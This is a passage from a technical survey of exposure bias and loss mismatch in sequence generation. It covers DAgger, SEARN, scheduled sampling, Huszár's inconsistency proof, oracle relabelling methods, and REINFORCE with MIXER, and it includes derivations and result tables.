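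Until its first disagreement, the learner is in a state that the expert could have reached and pays what the expert would pay. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the learner may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and the worst it can do is pay 1 for each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon,$$

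where $\pi^*$ is the expert.

With $T=100$ steps and a slip probability of $\epsilon=0.01$ at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is 1 if a slip affects only its own step. If a slip also makes every later step wrong, step $t$ is right only when none of the first $t$ steps had a slip, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of wrong steps is then $\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t)$, or about 37.

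There is also a milder way for slips to spread, in a construction that Matti Kääriäinen published in 2006. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, give his formula for the expected number of wrong labels in a sequence with two possible labels:

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

This formula comes from a chain in which every label should repeat the previous one. A slip flips all later labels until another slip flips them back, so a label is wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for $\epsilon=0.01$.

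| Steps | Slips do not spread | A slip flips later labels | A slip ruins all later steps | $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 | 10,000 |

The bound is uninformative at 1,000 steps because it exceeds the length of the run. Daumé and colleagues approximate Kääriäinen's formula by $T/2$ "for small $\epsilon$ or large $T$", but the approximation holds only for large $T$. For a fixed length and a very small $\epsilon$, the formula is close to $T^2\epsilon/2$, and the quadratic growth appears in this range.

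### SEARN

Daumé and colleagues proposed SEARN, an algorithm that trains on the states the learner reaches. It needs an oracle, a procedure that, given the correct answer, picks the best next label for any prefix, even one that contains errors. In tagging, where the loss counts wrong labels, the oracle simply returns the correct label for the current word, whatever the earlier labels were.

1. Start with the oracle as the current policy.
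2. Run the current policy on every training input and record each state it passes through.
3. In each state, try every possible next label, let the current policy finish the output, and compute the loss of the result. The cost of a label is this loss minus the loss for the best label.
4. Train a classifier to choose labels with a low cost.
5. Build a new policy that uses the new classifier with probability $\beta$ at each decision and the old policy otherwise.
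6. Repeat from step 2 until the policy hardly depends on the oracle, then remove the oracle.

In early iterations, almost all the states are correct prefixes, and the learner's own mistakes enter gradually. Because step 3 scores finished outputs, the designer can use any computable loss, including one that does not split into a sum over labels. SEARN therefore also addresses loss mismatch. However, a 20-word sentence with 45 possible tags per word requires 900 completions per iteration, unless the designer estimates each tag's loss by letting the oracle finish the sentence.

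Daumé and colleagues prove that the final policy's loss is at most

$$L(\pi)+2T\,\ell_{\text{avg}}\ln T+\frac{(1+\ln T)\,c_{\max}}{T},$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the oracle's loss, $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is the average cost of the classifiers' choices and $c_{\max}$ is the expected loss of the worst output. At $T=100$ the factor on $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is about 921, against 10,000 for $\epsilon$ in the quadratic bound. The two error terms are not the same quantity, though. The cost of a label in SEARN already includes the damage it does to the rest of the output, so if one slip ruins everything after it, $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is large to begin with.

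The proof also uses $\beta=1/T^3$ and $2T^3\ln T$ iterations, which is about nine million iterations when $T=100$. Daumé and colleagues call these choices pessimistic and in practice pick $\beta$ using held-out data.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, wanted a single deterministic policy instead of SEARN's random mixture, and far fewer iterations. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains a policy on the expert's own runs. It then runs this policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy visited, adds these pairs to the data, and trains a new policy on all the data so far. After $N$ rounds it returns the policy that does best on validation runs. DAgger can also let the expert choose some of the actions during runs in early rounds, because a poor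 policy would otherwise fill the data with states that a better one never reaches.

The guarantee depends on a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\epsilon$ now be the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. Consider a run in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Handing one more step to the learner changes the expected cost only if the two disagree there, and then by at most $u$. Going from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner takes $T$ such changes, so

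$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon.$$

DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. Its guarantee uses $\epsilon_N$, the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected in training. It can be higher than the $\epsilon$ of behaviour cloning, because one policy must now fit both the expert's states and the states that follow mistakes. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

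The improvement over behaviour cloning therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. With $T=100$, an error rate of 0.01 and mistakes that each add 2 to the total cost, the extra cost is at most 2. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is also 100, the same as for behaviour cloning. When the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1.

DAgger also needs an expert who can label any state. A human can say how to steer a car that is leaving the road, but would find it much harder to say which token should follow "the ship ship" when the reference is "the ship left the harbour". Scheduled sampling, a 2015 method for neural text generators, uses the reference's fourth token as the label, so it trains the model to continue "the ship ship" with "the".

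### Tests on games, handwriting and document search

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer from the screen image, with a human as the expert. The track floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. More laps of expert driving did not help behaviour cloning, because the laps were similar and none included a recovery from a bad position. After 15 training rounds of one lap each, DAgger's controller never fell off. A mixture method that Ross and Bagnell had proposed in 2010 still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

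Ross and colleagues' second game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when standing right against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of some 4,200 to 4,300, and beat every version of SEARN that they tried.

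The gain was much smaller on the task closest to language, reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of the letters right. Teacher forcing with the previous letter as an extra input reached 83.6%, and DAgger 85.5%. A mistake on one letter doesn't change the image of the next, so the learner's errors leave most of its input unaffected.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, found a larger effect in a system whose mistakes stay in its input. The system answers questions that need several documents by searching for one passage at a time and adding each passage it finds to the next query. Under teacher forcing, the earlier passages in a training query are always correct. On test questions that needed four passages, 70% of the queries at the third step and 89% at the fourth contained a wrong passage. The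 system found a missing passage 28% of the time when the query contained a wrong one, and 67% of the time when it did not.

The wrong passages cause less than half of this gap. Hard questions lead to more mistakes, and they would also be hard with a clean query. When Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from contaminated queries and searched again, the success rate rose by 11 points. Exposure bias therefore lowers the success rate substantially, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

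They then retrained the system in the manner of DAgger. The oracle needed no extra annotation, because the training data list the passages each question needs, and the correct target after any mistake is the earliest one still missing. Half of the training queries came from the current system's own searches, and they collected new ones every epoch. The retrained system did about as well as the old one from clean queries and recovered far more often after mistakes. Inserting random wrong passages into correct queries gave only about half of the benefit, and using the system's own mistakes, collected only once, gave only slightly more than that. The full benefit therefore required errors from the current model, as in DAgger.

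### When length does not matter

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate $\epsilon$ and covers the worst case. In 2024, theorists instead studied how far a learner falls short of the expert after training on a certain number of demonstrations with log loss, the loss that maximum likelihood uses. Under certain conditions, this gap does not depend on the length of the run.

The simplest case takes a few lines. Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, and the learner picks from $M$ deterministic policies that include the expert's. A policy that rules out an action the expert took has infinite log loss, so maximum likelihood returns a policy that matches all $n$ demonstrations from start to finish. Let $q$ be the probability that a policy departs from the expert somewhere in a run. Such a policy passes all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}$.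 Allowing for all $M$ candidates, the learner's policy has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$q\le\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the total cost of a run is at most $R$, the extra cost is at most $R\ln(M/\delta)/n$. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the learner departs from the expert in at most 0.18% of runs, regardless of their length.

This requires a total cost that does not grow with length, such as a single score for success or failure. If every step can cost 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$. The set of candidate policies must also contain the expert and must not grow with length. A network that uses the same weights at every step meets the length condition, but a separate classifier for each step does not.

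The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A policy that makes one error in 0.18% of 100-step runs has a per-step error rate of 0.0018%, so $T^2\epsilon$ is 0.18 steps, the same as $Rq$ with $R=100$. The quadratic growth appears when $\epsilon$ stays fixed as runs get longer. With a fixed number of demonstrations, however, the $\epsilon$ remaining after training shrinks as the demonstrations get longer, because they contain more chances to expose a bad policy.

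For text, where many next tokens are acceptable, the comparison has to be between distributions. With $P$ for the data and $Q$ for the model as before, let $s$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a complete output. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[s]-\mathbb{E}_P[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The left side concerns texts the model generates from its own prefixes. The right side is the forward KL, which is a sum of next-token errors on correct prefixes. Teacher forcing therefore controls the quality of generated text if that sum is small. With 100 tokens and a KL of 0.0001 per token, the average score can differ by at most 0.07. With 0.01 per token the limit is 0.71, which is a weak guarantee. The limit is also 0.71 for 10,000 tokens at 0.0001 each.

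Two of the conditions are realistic, because language models share their weights across positions and users often judge an answer simply as right or wrong. The assumption that the model family contains the true distribution is unrealistic, so some error per token remains and the sum grows with the length of the output. Engineers cannot calculate the sum from the training loss, because the loss also includes the unknown entropy of the text. The inequality also applies only to plain sampling. Beam search, a lower temperature and top-p sampling all draw outputs from a different distribution than $Q$, and can lead the model to prefixes that are rare under both $P$ and $Q$.

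## Scheduled sampling and the case against it, 2015 to 2021

A text generator usually has only a reference output in place of the expert that DAgger needs. The same problem arises for models that predict the next state of a physical system and then take their own prediction as input. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) uses the recorded data as the expert. Its algorithm, Data as Demonstrator, runs a trained one-step model from the start of each recording and pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one time step later. It adds these pairs to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats.

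In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues tried it on recordings of a toy slot car. A linear model fitted in the usual way had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, so an error in the worst direction grew by 1.22% a step, or about 38-fold over 300 steps. Retraining lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986 and cut the error 300 steps ahead from 0.54 to 0.03, where 1 is the whole track. On a second recording, the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079.

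They also prove a guarantee, but it holds only if some model fits the added pairs well. The pairs can contradict each other, since two similar predictions may come with different recorded successors. Such contradictions are much more common in text. Forecasting researchers still cite the method as a remedy for compounding error, for instance in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026).

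### A coin flip for every token

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought the idea to text generators. While training on a reference $w_1,\dots,w_T$, their algorithm builds a second sequence $\tilde w$, which serves as the prefix. At each position it flips a coin:

$$\tilde w_t=\begin{cases}w_t & \text{with probability }\epsilon_i,\\ \text{a token from } p(\cdot\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

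The loss is the usual negative log-likelihood with the new prefix, $-\sum_t\log p(w_t\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_{t-1})$. Setting $\epsilon_i=1$ gives teacher forcing, while with $\epsilon_i=0$ the model is conditioned only on its own output, as it is at generation time.

An untrained model produces random tokens, so Bengio and colleagues start with $\epsilon_i$ near 1 and lower it as the batch number $i$ rises. They propose three schedules.

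| Schedule | Probability $\epsilon_i$ of using the true token |
|---|---|
| Linear | $\max(\epsilon,\,k-ci)$, where $\epsilon$ is a floor |
| Exponential | $k^i$, with $k<1$ |
| Inverse sigmoid | $k/(k+e^{i/k})$, with $k\ge1$ |

The inverse sigmoid schedule begins with a long stretch of nearly pure teacher forcing. With $k=1{,}000$, the probability of feeding the true previous token stays above 0.99 for the first 2,300 batches, reaches one half at about 6,900 and falls to 0.01 at about 11,500.

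Scheduled sampling took no longer than ordinary training, because a recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time anyway. Its designers told the NeurIPS reviewers that a captioning model took about a week to train, so an algorithm like SEARN, which trains a new model in every round, was not feasible.

### Gains on captions, parse trees and speech

The first test was image captioning, with 75,000 images for training and 5,000 for evaluation. The table gives BLEU-4, the BLEU score described earlier, and CIDEr, which also measures overlap with human captions.

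| Source of the prefixes | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Same method, but with random words in place of the model's | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Model only, from the start | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling also helped the team win the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. A reviewer had asked whether random labels would do as well, and the third row shows the results of that test. Random labels produced over half of the gain in CIDEr and about a fifth of the gain in BLEU-4, so part of the benefit comes from adding noise to the prefix, which helps keep the network from relying too heavily on the prefix.

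The gain also depended on the schedule. In their reply to the reviewers, Bengio and colleagues listed CIDEr scores for increasingly aggressive schedules: 89.5, 90.0, 90.1, 90.7, 92.1, and then 89.6 "and worse". The published figure, 92.1, is the highest of these, and random words scored higher than all the other settings.

The second test was parsing, in which the model writes a sentence's parse tree as a string of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.54 to 88.08. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, raised it to 87.0, and the two methods together raised it to 88.68. With only 40,000 training sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had corrected a mismatch between training and inference or just reduced overfitting.

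The speech experiment shows exposure bias far more clearly. The model labels each short frame of an utterance, and utterances average 304 frames. The table gives the percentage of frames labeled incorrectly, first when the model reads the correct previous labels (on validation data) and then when it reads its own predicted labels (on test data).

| True labels in the prefix, start to end of the schedule | Error after correct labels | Error after its own labels |
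|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| 90% to 50% | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| 50% to 0% | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| 25% to 0% | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 0% throughout | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The same label usually lasts for several frames, so a model that always reads the correct previous label can do well by repeating it. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the baseline learned to do this and made too little use of the sound. The models that read mostly their own labels in training learned to rely on the sound, and their error hardly depends on whether they read the correct labels or their own. They did worse than the baseline when given the correct previous label, but better when they had to read their own predictions, as they would in actual use. The baseline was unusually easy to beat, though, because the researchers left out the hidden Markov model that normally smooths such a system's predictions.

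### The target stays put

Scheduled sampling changes the prefix but not the target, which is always the reference's next token. This is harmless in the speech task, where each frame has its own correct label whatever the model predicted for the previous one, but it is often harmful in text. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model samples "walk" after "I took a". The next target is still the reference's fifth word, "walk", so the model learns to continue "I took a walk" with another "walk".

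Translation has the same trouble even when the model chooses a good word. *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "We should comply with the rule" and the model picks "abide" instead of "comply". The next target word is still "with", so training teaches the model to write "abide with the rule".

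Flipping the coin separately for each token limits the damage from the model's own errors, because the correct tokens mixed in keep the prefix close to the reference. When Bengio and colleagues flipped it once per caption, so that the model read either the whole reference or only its own words, the results were as bad as when it always read its own. They knew of a parser by Goldberg and Nivre that adapts its targets to the model's earlier decisions, but they did not adapt their own targets this way.

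### Huszár's two-symbol proof

In November 2015, Huszár showed that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that it can fail to learn the true distribution even with unlimited data and a model family that contains that distribution.

Two symbols are enough for the proof. Let $P$ be the data distribution, $Q$ the model and $\epsilon$ the probability of keeping the true first symbol. If the algorithm keeps it, the target follows $P(x_2\mid x_1)$, as in maximum likelihood. Otherwise the model reads a symbol $z$ of its own, while the target belongs to a true first symbol that the model never sees. The target then has nothing to do with $z$ and follows the overall distribution $P(x_2)$. The first symbol has no prefix, so training fits it correctly, and true and sampled first symbols are equally distributed. The best prediction after $z$ is therefore a mixture:

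$$Q(x_2\mid z)=\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid z)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2).$$

Suppose the first symbol is A or B with equal probability and the second always copies it. With $\epsilon=0.5$, out of a hundred training examples in which the model reads A, the A is real in fifty, and the target is A. In the other fifty the model sampled the A itself. The target still copies the true first symbol, so it is A in 25 of these and B in 25. The best model therefore copies only 75% of the time. With $\epsilon=0$ it copies half the time, so it ignores the first symbol. The true model would have an infinite loss under scheduled sampling, because it gives B zero probability after A and the altered training data contain that pair.

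Maximum likelihood learns this rule perfectly. The greeting corpus from the first section has the same structure, so scheduled sampling with $\epsilon=0.5$ would make a model that had learned the corpus exactly produce "good Tag" or "guten morning" a quarter of the time.

For longer sequences, Huszár expects the method to push a network toward memorising which symbols are common at each position and using its hidden state as "a simple counter". Such a model recovers well from mistakes because its predictions don't depend on them. He guesses that in the captioning experiment, training stopped before it converged, and that early stopping, the schedule and the model's structure happened to combine well. This is consistent with the scores, which rose and then collapsed as the schedule grew more aggressive.

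His proof assumes a model with no input. When there is an input, the size of the effect depends on how much of the output the input leaves undetermined. If the input determines the output completely, $P(x_2\mid x_1)$ and $P(x_2)$ are the same once both are conditioned on the input, and the mixture does no harm. Parsing is close to this case, with a perplexity of 1.1 (roughly the number of equally likely choices at each step), while captioning has a perplexity of 7. Free text has no input and many possible next words, so the objection is strongest for the kind of model that later became dominant.

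### Likelihood as the culprit, and adversarial training

Huszár also thought that Bengio and colleagues were wrong to blame garbled samples on unfamiliar prefixes. He blamed the loss itself, a case of loss mismatch. His ideal objective, the reverse KL, has two parts. The first, $-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P(x)]$, penalises improbable texts, but on its own it would favour a model that always produces the single most likely text. The second counters this by rewarding variety, measured by the entropy of $Q$.

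Since engineers cannot compute it, he proposed a family of substitutes. With $M=\pi P+(1-\pi)Q$,

$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi=\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

For $\pi$ near 0 this is proportional to the forward KL, and for $\pi$ near 1 to the reverse.

Adversarial training approximately minimises the version with $\pi=\tfrac12$. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. This works well for images because a small change in the generator's weights slightly changes each pixel, so the generator can be trained with the discriminator's gradient. Tokens are discrete, and no gradient passes through the choice of token, as Huszár warned. The 2017 paper on maximum-likelihood augmented adversarial networks avoids this problem by using the discriminator's output to weight the generator's samples,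 then raising the likelihood of each sample in proportion to its weight. With a perfect discriminator the weights equal $P/Q$, so the weighted samples follow the data distribution and the method again minimises the forward KL, the objective Huszár wanted to replace. With a real discriminator it may behave differently.

### Oracles that relabel wrong prefixes

SEARN had already shown how to correct the targets, and *SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) adapted its procedure to recurrent networks. The algorithm tries every next token $a$ and scores the finished output to get a cost $c(a)$. It then trains the network toward either the lowest-cost token or a distribution proportional to $e^{-\alpha c(a)}$, which also gives credit to tokens that are nearly as good.

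On handwriting recognition, the error fell from 2.8% under maximum likelihood to 1.0%. On repairing text in which 30% of the characters had been replaced at random, it fell from 19.3% to 17.7% when the prefixes came from the network. With correct prefixes and the same way of computing costs, it was 19.5%, so better targets alone did not help on this task.

The full algorithm took too much computation for translation, since a 25-word sentence with a vocabulary of 22,822 words needs more than half a million completions. Leblond and colleagues tried only 25 words per position instead, and BLEU on German to English rose from 24.8 to 26.8, or from 27.4 to 28.2 with dropout. This time they had to use correct prefixes, because the network's own prefixes worked poorly. They also tried scheduled sampling on the same data, using a schedule its inventors had privately recommended, and saw no improvement.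 So the gain in translation came from the training targets, and it was smaller than the gain from dropout.

*Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, by Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, introduced an oracle that needs much less computation for tasks that use edit distance, such as speech recognition. No completion can remove the edits a prefix already needs, and copying the rest of the reference from the best-matching point adds no more. The algorithm therefore compares the prefix with every prefix of the reference, finds those at the smallest edit distance, and uses the tokens that follow them as targets. The table shows this for the prefix "I took a walk" and the reference "I took a long walk".

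| Part of the reference | Edit distance from "I took a walk" | Next token in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 4 | I |
| I | 3 | took |
| I took | 2 | a |
| I took a | 1 | long |
| I took a long | 1 | walk |
| I took a long walk | 1 | (end) |

Three rows tie at a distance of 1, so the targets are "long", "walk" and the end of the sentence, with a probability of one third each. Ending the sentence is the sensible choice, but the oracle gives "walk" the same probability because "I took a walk walk" is also one edit from the reference. This doesn't hurt a speech recogniser's score, which is the edit distance, but the repeated word would be a mistake in written English.

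The experiments on recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text separate the effect of the targets from that of the prefixes.

| Training method | Prefixes | Targets | Character errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | correct | next reference token | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Scheduled sampling, best schedule | mixed | next reference token | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Scheduled sampling, always sampling | the model's own | next reference token | 12.1% | 35.6% |
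| Optimal completion distillation | the model's own | best tokens by edit distance | 3.1% | 9.3% |

The last two rows use the same kind of prefix, but their error differs by a factor of four. The relabelled version needed no schedule and no teacher forcing at the start, although more than a quarter of its prefix tokens differed from the reference for most of training. Keeping all tied targets also mattered, since keeping only one gave 3.3% and 10.2% even with the best rule for choosing it. On the larger Librispeech corpus, word errors on clean speech fell from 5.7% to 4.5%.

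### Better prefixes and the transformer

BLEU has no such shortcut, so translation researchers mostly kept the reference's next word as the target and changed the prefixes. Zhang and colleagues used beam search to produce three translations of each training sentence, forced them to the reference's length, and kept the one with the highest BLEU. They then built prefixes by choosing at random between its words and the reference's. Such a prefix resembles the reference, so the reference's next word should fit it more often.

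On Chinese to English, a recurrent model scored 37.73 with teacher forcing, 38.94 when its own most probable words were mixed into the prefix, and 39.56 when the words came from the best of the three translations. Adding random noise to the choice of words raised the last score to 40.09. This 0.53-point gain is almost as large as the gain from choosing whole sentences instead of single words, which again suggests that some of the benefit is regularisation. On a transformer, the sentence-level method gained 1.5 points over a baseline of 47.21.

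Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less exposure bias, citing the fact that the new model gave 65% of reference words a higher probability than the baseline did. This is weak evidence, because a model that improved for any other reason could show the same pattern.

Scheduled sampling prevents a transformer from being trained in one pass, because each prefix depends on the tokens sampled before it. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) calls the method "inherently a *sequential* algorithm". In *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, Mihaylova and Martins (2019) replaced the sequential process with two passes. In the first, the model reads the correct translation and predicts a word at every position. Some of the correct words are then randomly replaced with these predictions, and the loss is computed from a second pass over the mixture. The inserted errors are milder than those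 the model makes when it generates text, because it predicts each word from a correct prefix, so one inserted error never leads to another.

Inserting the most probable word cut test BLEU from 29.62 to 20.57 on German to English and from 19.46 to 15.13 on Japanese to English. Inserting a weighted average of the vectors for several words worked better. All six versions of this method scored slightly below teacher forcing on German to English and 0.2 to 1.4 points above it on Japanese to English. Backpropagating through the first pass as well, which Bengio and colleagues had left for future work, made every version worse.

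### Forgetting how to use a correct prefix

*Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021) was the first paper to check whether scheduled sampling makes models ignore their prefixes, as Huszár predicted. Korakakis and Vlachos traced each predicted word back through a transformer to measure the relative contributions of the source sentence and the prefix. In a model trained by maximum likelihood, the source's share shrank as the translation grew longer, especially after prefixes unrelated to the source. It shrank less in a model trained with scheduled sampling. Korakakis and Vlachos took this as confirming Huszár's prediction, but considered the change useful in translation, where the source is always correct but the prefix may contain errors.

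They then measured what it cost, by giving trained transformers the correct prefix at every step of the test. The table shows BLEU.

| Language pair and training | Reading its own prefix | Reading the correct prefix |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, maximum likelihood | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| German to English, scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| Vietnamese to English, maximum likelihood | 27.13 | 29.14 |
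| Vietnamese to English, scheduled sampling | 27.57 | 22.42 |

Giving a correct prefix to the models trained with scheduled sampling lowered their score by about five points, ten times what the method had gained in normal use. The prefix should have helped, if only because it reveals the reference's wording. The score would not have changed if the models ignored the prefix, so they have become worse at continuing correct text. The same happened to the speech models of 2015, whose error after correct labels rose from 15% to 34%.

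Korakakis and Vlachos treat this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill while a network learns a new one, and apply a known remedy. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the scheduled sampling loss,

$$\lambda\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{*})^2,$$

where $\theta_j^{*}$ is the value of weight $j$ at the end of teacher forcing and $F_j$ estimates how much predictions after correct prefixes depend on it. Weights that matter for correct prefixes stay close to their old values, and the others can adapt to the model's own output.

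The penalty raised BLEU by another 0.42 to 0.73 points over plain scheduled sampling on four language pairs, with both recurrent networks and transformers. For the German to English transformer, the score rose from 34.08 under maximum likelihood to 34.65 with scheduled sampling and 35.19 with the penalty added. People rated a hundred of its translations for adequacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average ratings for the three methods were 4.23, 4.35 and 4.41, respectively. The penalty keeps the model near the maximum-likelihood solution, which Huszár proved scheduled sampling moves away from.

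## Training on the evaluation metric, 2003 to 2020

Scheduled sampling still uses a next-token loss, so it does not address loss mismatch, which can be large. Suppose two translation models assign the following probabilities to their outputs for one source sentence. Near-copies differ from the reference by a word or so and score 0.8 out of 1 on the metric.

| Output | Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
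| The reference | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Near-copies of the reference | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Worthless translations | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Training loss | | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Expected score | | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Model A has the lower maximum-likelihood loss, although 60% of its samples are worthless, because the loss depends only on the probability of the reference and not on how the model divides the rest. If the corpus had many references for each sentence, some would be near-copies, and A would have a high loss on those, but most translation corpora have only one reference per sentence.

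The obvious remedy is to maximise the expected score, but there are far too many possible outputs to sum over. A metric such as BLEU also has no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally swaps one word for another.

### Tuning a handful of weights

Statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of a few features, such as a language model's log-probability and the length of the output. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) chose the weights that scored best on the evaluation metric itself.

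Och's method varies one weight $\lambda$ at a time, so each candidate's total is a straight line in $\lambda$. If candidate X has a total of $2+\lambda$ and candidate Y a total of $1+2\lambda$, the system outputs X for any $\lambda$ below 1 and Y for any $\lambda$ above 1, so the error for this sentence has only two possible values. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey et al., 2008) describes how the procedure computes this error curve exactly for each feature, combines the curves of all sentences and picks the best weight. The method needs no gradient, but tuning one weight at a time is impractical for a neural network with millions of weights.

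Minimum risk training replaces the error of the top candidate with the average error of all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the model's weights, so it has a gradient. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) cites Goel and Byrne's 2000 work on speech recognition as an early example, and David Smith and Jason Eisner applied the idea to statistical translation in 2006. Speech researchers also tried other losses based on the metric. *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction* (2015) uses the error rate to set a desired score for every possible output, and this loss led to fewer character errors than cross-entropy.

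### The REINFORCE gradient

Ronald Williams, who had named teacher forcing with Zipser, published the REINFORCE algorithm in 1992. It estimates the gradient of an expected reward without differentiating the reward. Let $r(y)$ be the score of output $y$ for input $x$. The expected score is $R(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$,

$$\nabla R=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

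The last sum is an average over the model's own outputs, so REINFORCE can estimate it by sampling one output, scoring it, and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by the score. This is the maximum-likelihood update with the sample in place of the reference, scaled by the score. Because the prefixes come from the model, REINFORCE addresses exposure bias as well as loss mismatch.

The estimate is noisy, however. Suppose there are two outputs, each with probability 0.5, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. Let $\theta$ be the better output's score minus the other's, before the softmax. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the better output and −0.5 for the other, so a single sample gives an estimate of 0.45 or −0.35. The average is 0.05, the true gradient, but half of the updates make the worse output more likely.

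Subtracting a constant $b$, called the baseline, from the reward reduces the noise. With $b=0.8$, the two estimates become 0.1 × 0.5 and −0.1 × −0.5, and both equal 0.05. A baseline never changes the average, as long as it does not depend on the sampled output, because

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

### MIXER

REINFORCE cannot train a text generator from scratch. A network with random weights chooses among some 10,000 words at every step and almost never produces a sentence with a score above zero. MIXER, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced the term "exposure bias", therefore starts from a model trained by maximum likelihood and extends REINFORCE backwards from the end of the sentence:

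1. Train the network with cross-entropy on correct prefixes for 20 epochs, or 25 for translation.
2. For the next five epochs, use cross-entropy for all but the last two tokens of each sequence (three for translation). Let the model sample the last tokens itself, score the finished output, and train those tokens with REINFORCE.
3. Start REINFORCE two or three tokens earlier and train for another five epochs.
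4. Repeat step 3 until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence.

For translations of up to 25 tokens, the gradual schedule takes eight stages of five epochs after the first phase. The reward is BLEU or, for summaries, ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that occur in the output. The baseline is a linear function of the network's hidden state, trained to predict the final reward at each step. When the researchers mixed the two losses without the gradual schedule, training failed to make progress.

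The table gives the scores for greedy decoding on three tasks. The summaries are headlines for news stories, and the translations are from German to English. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

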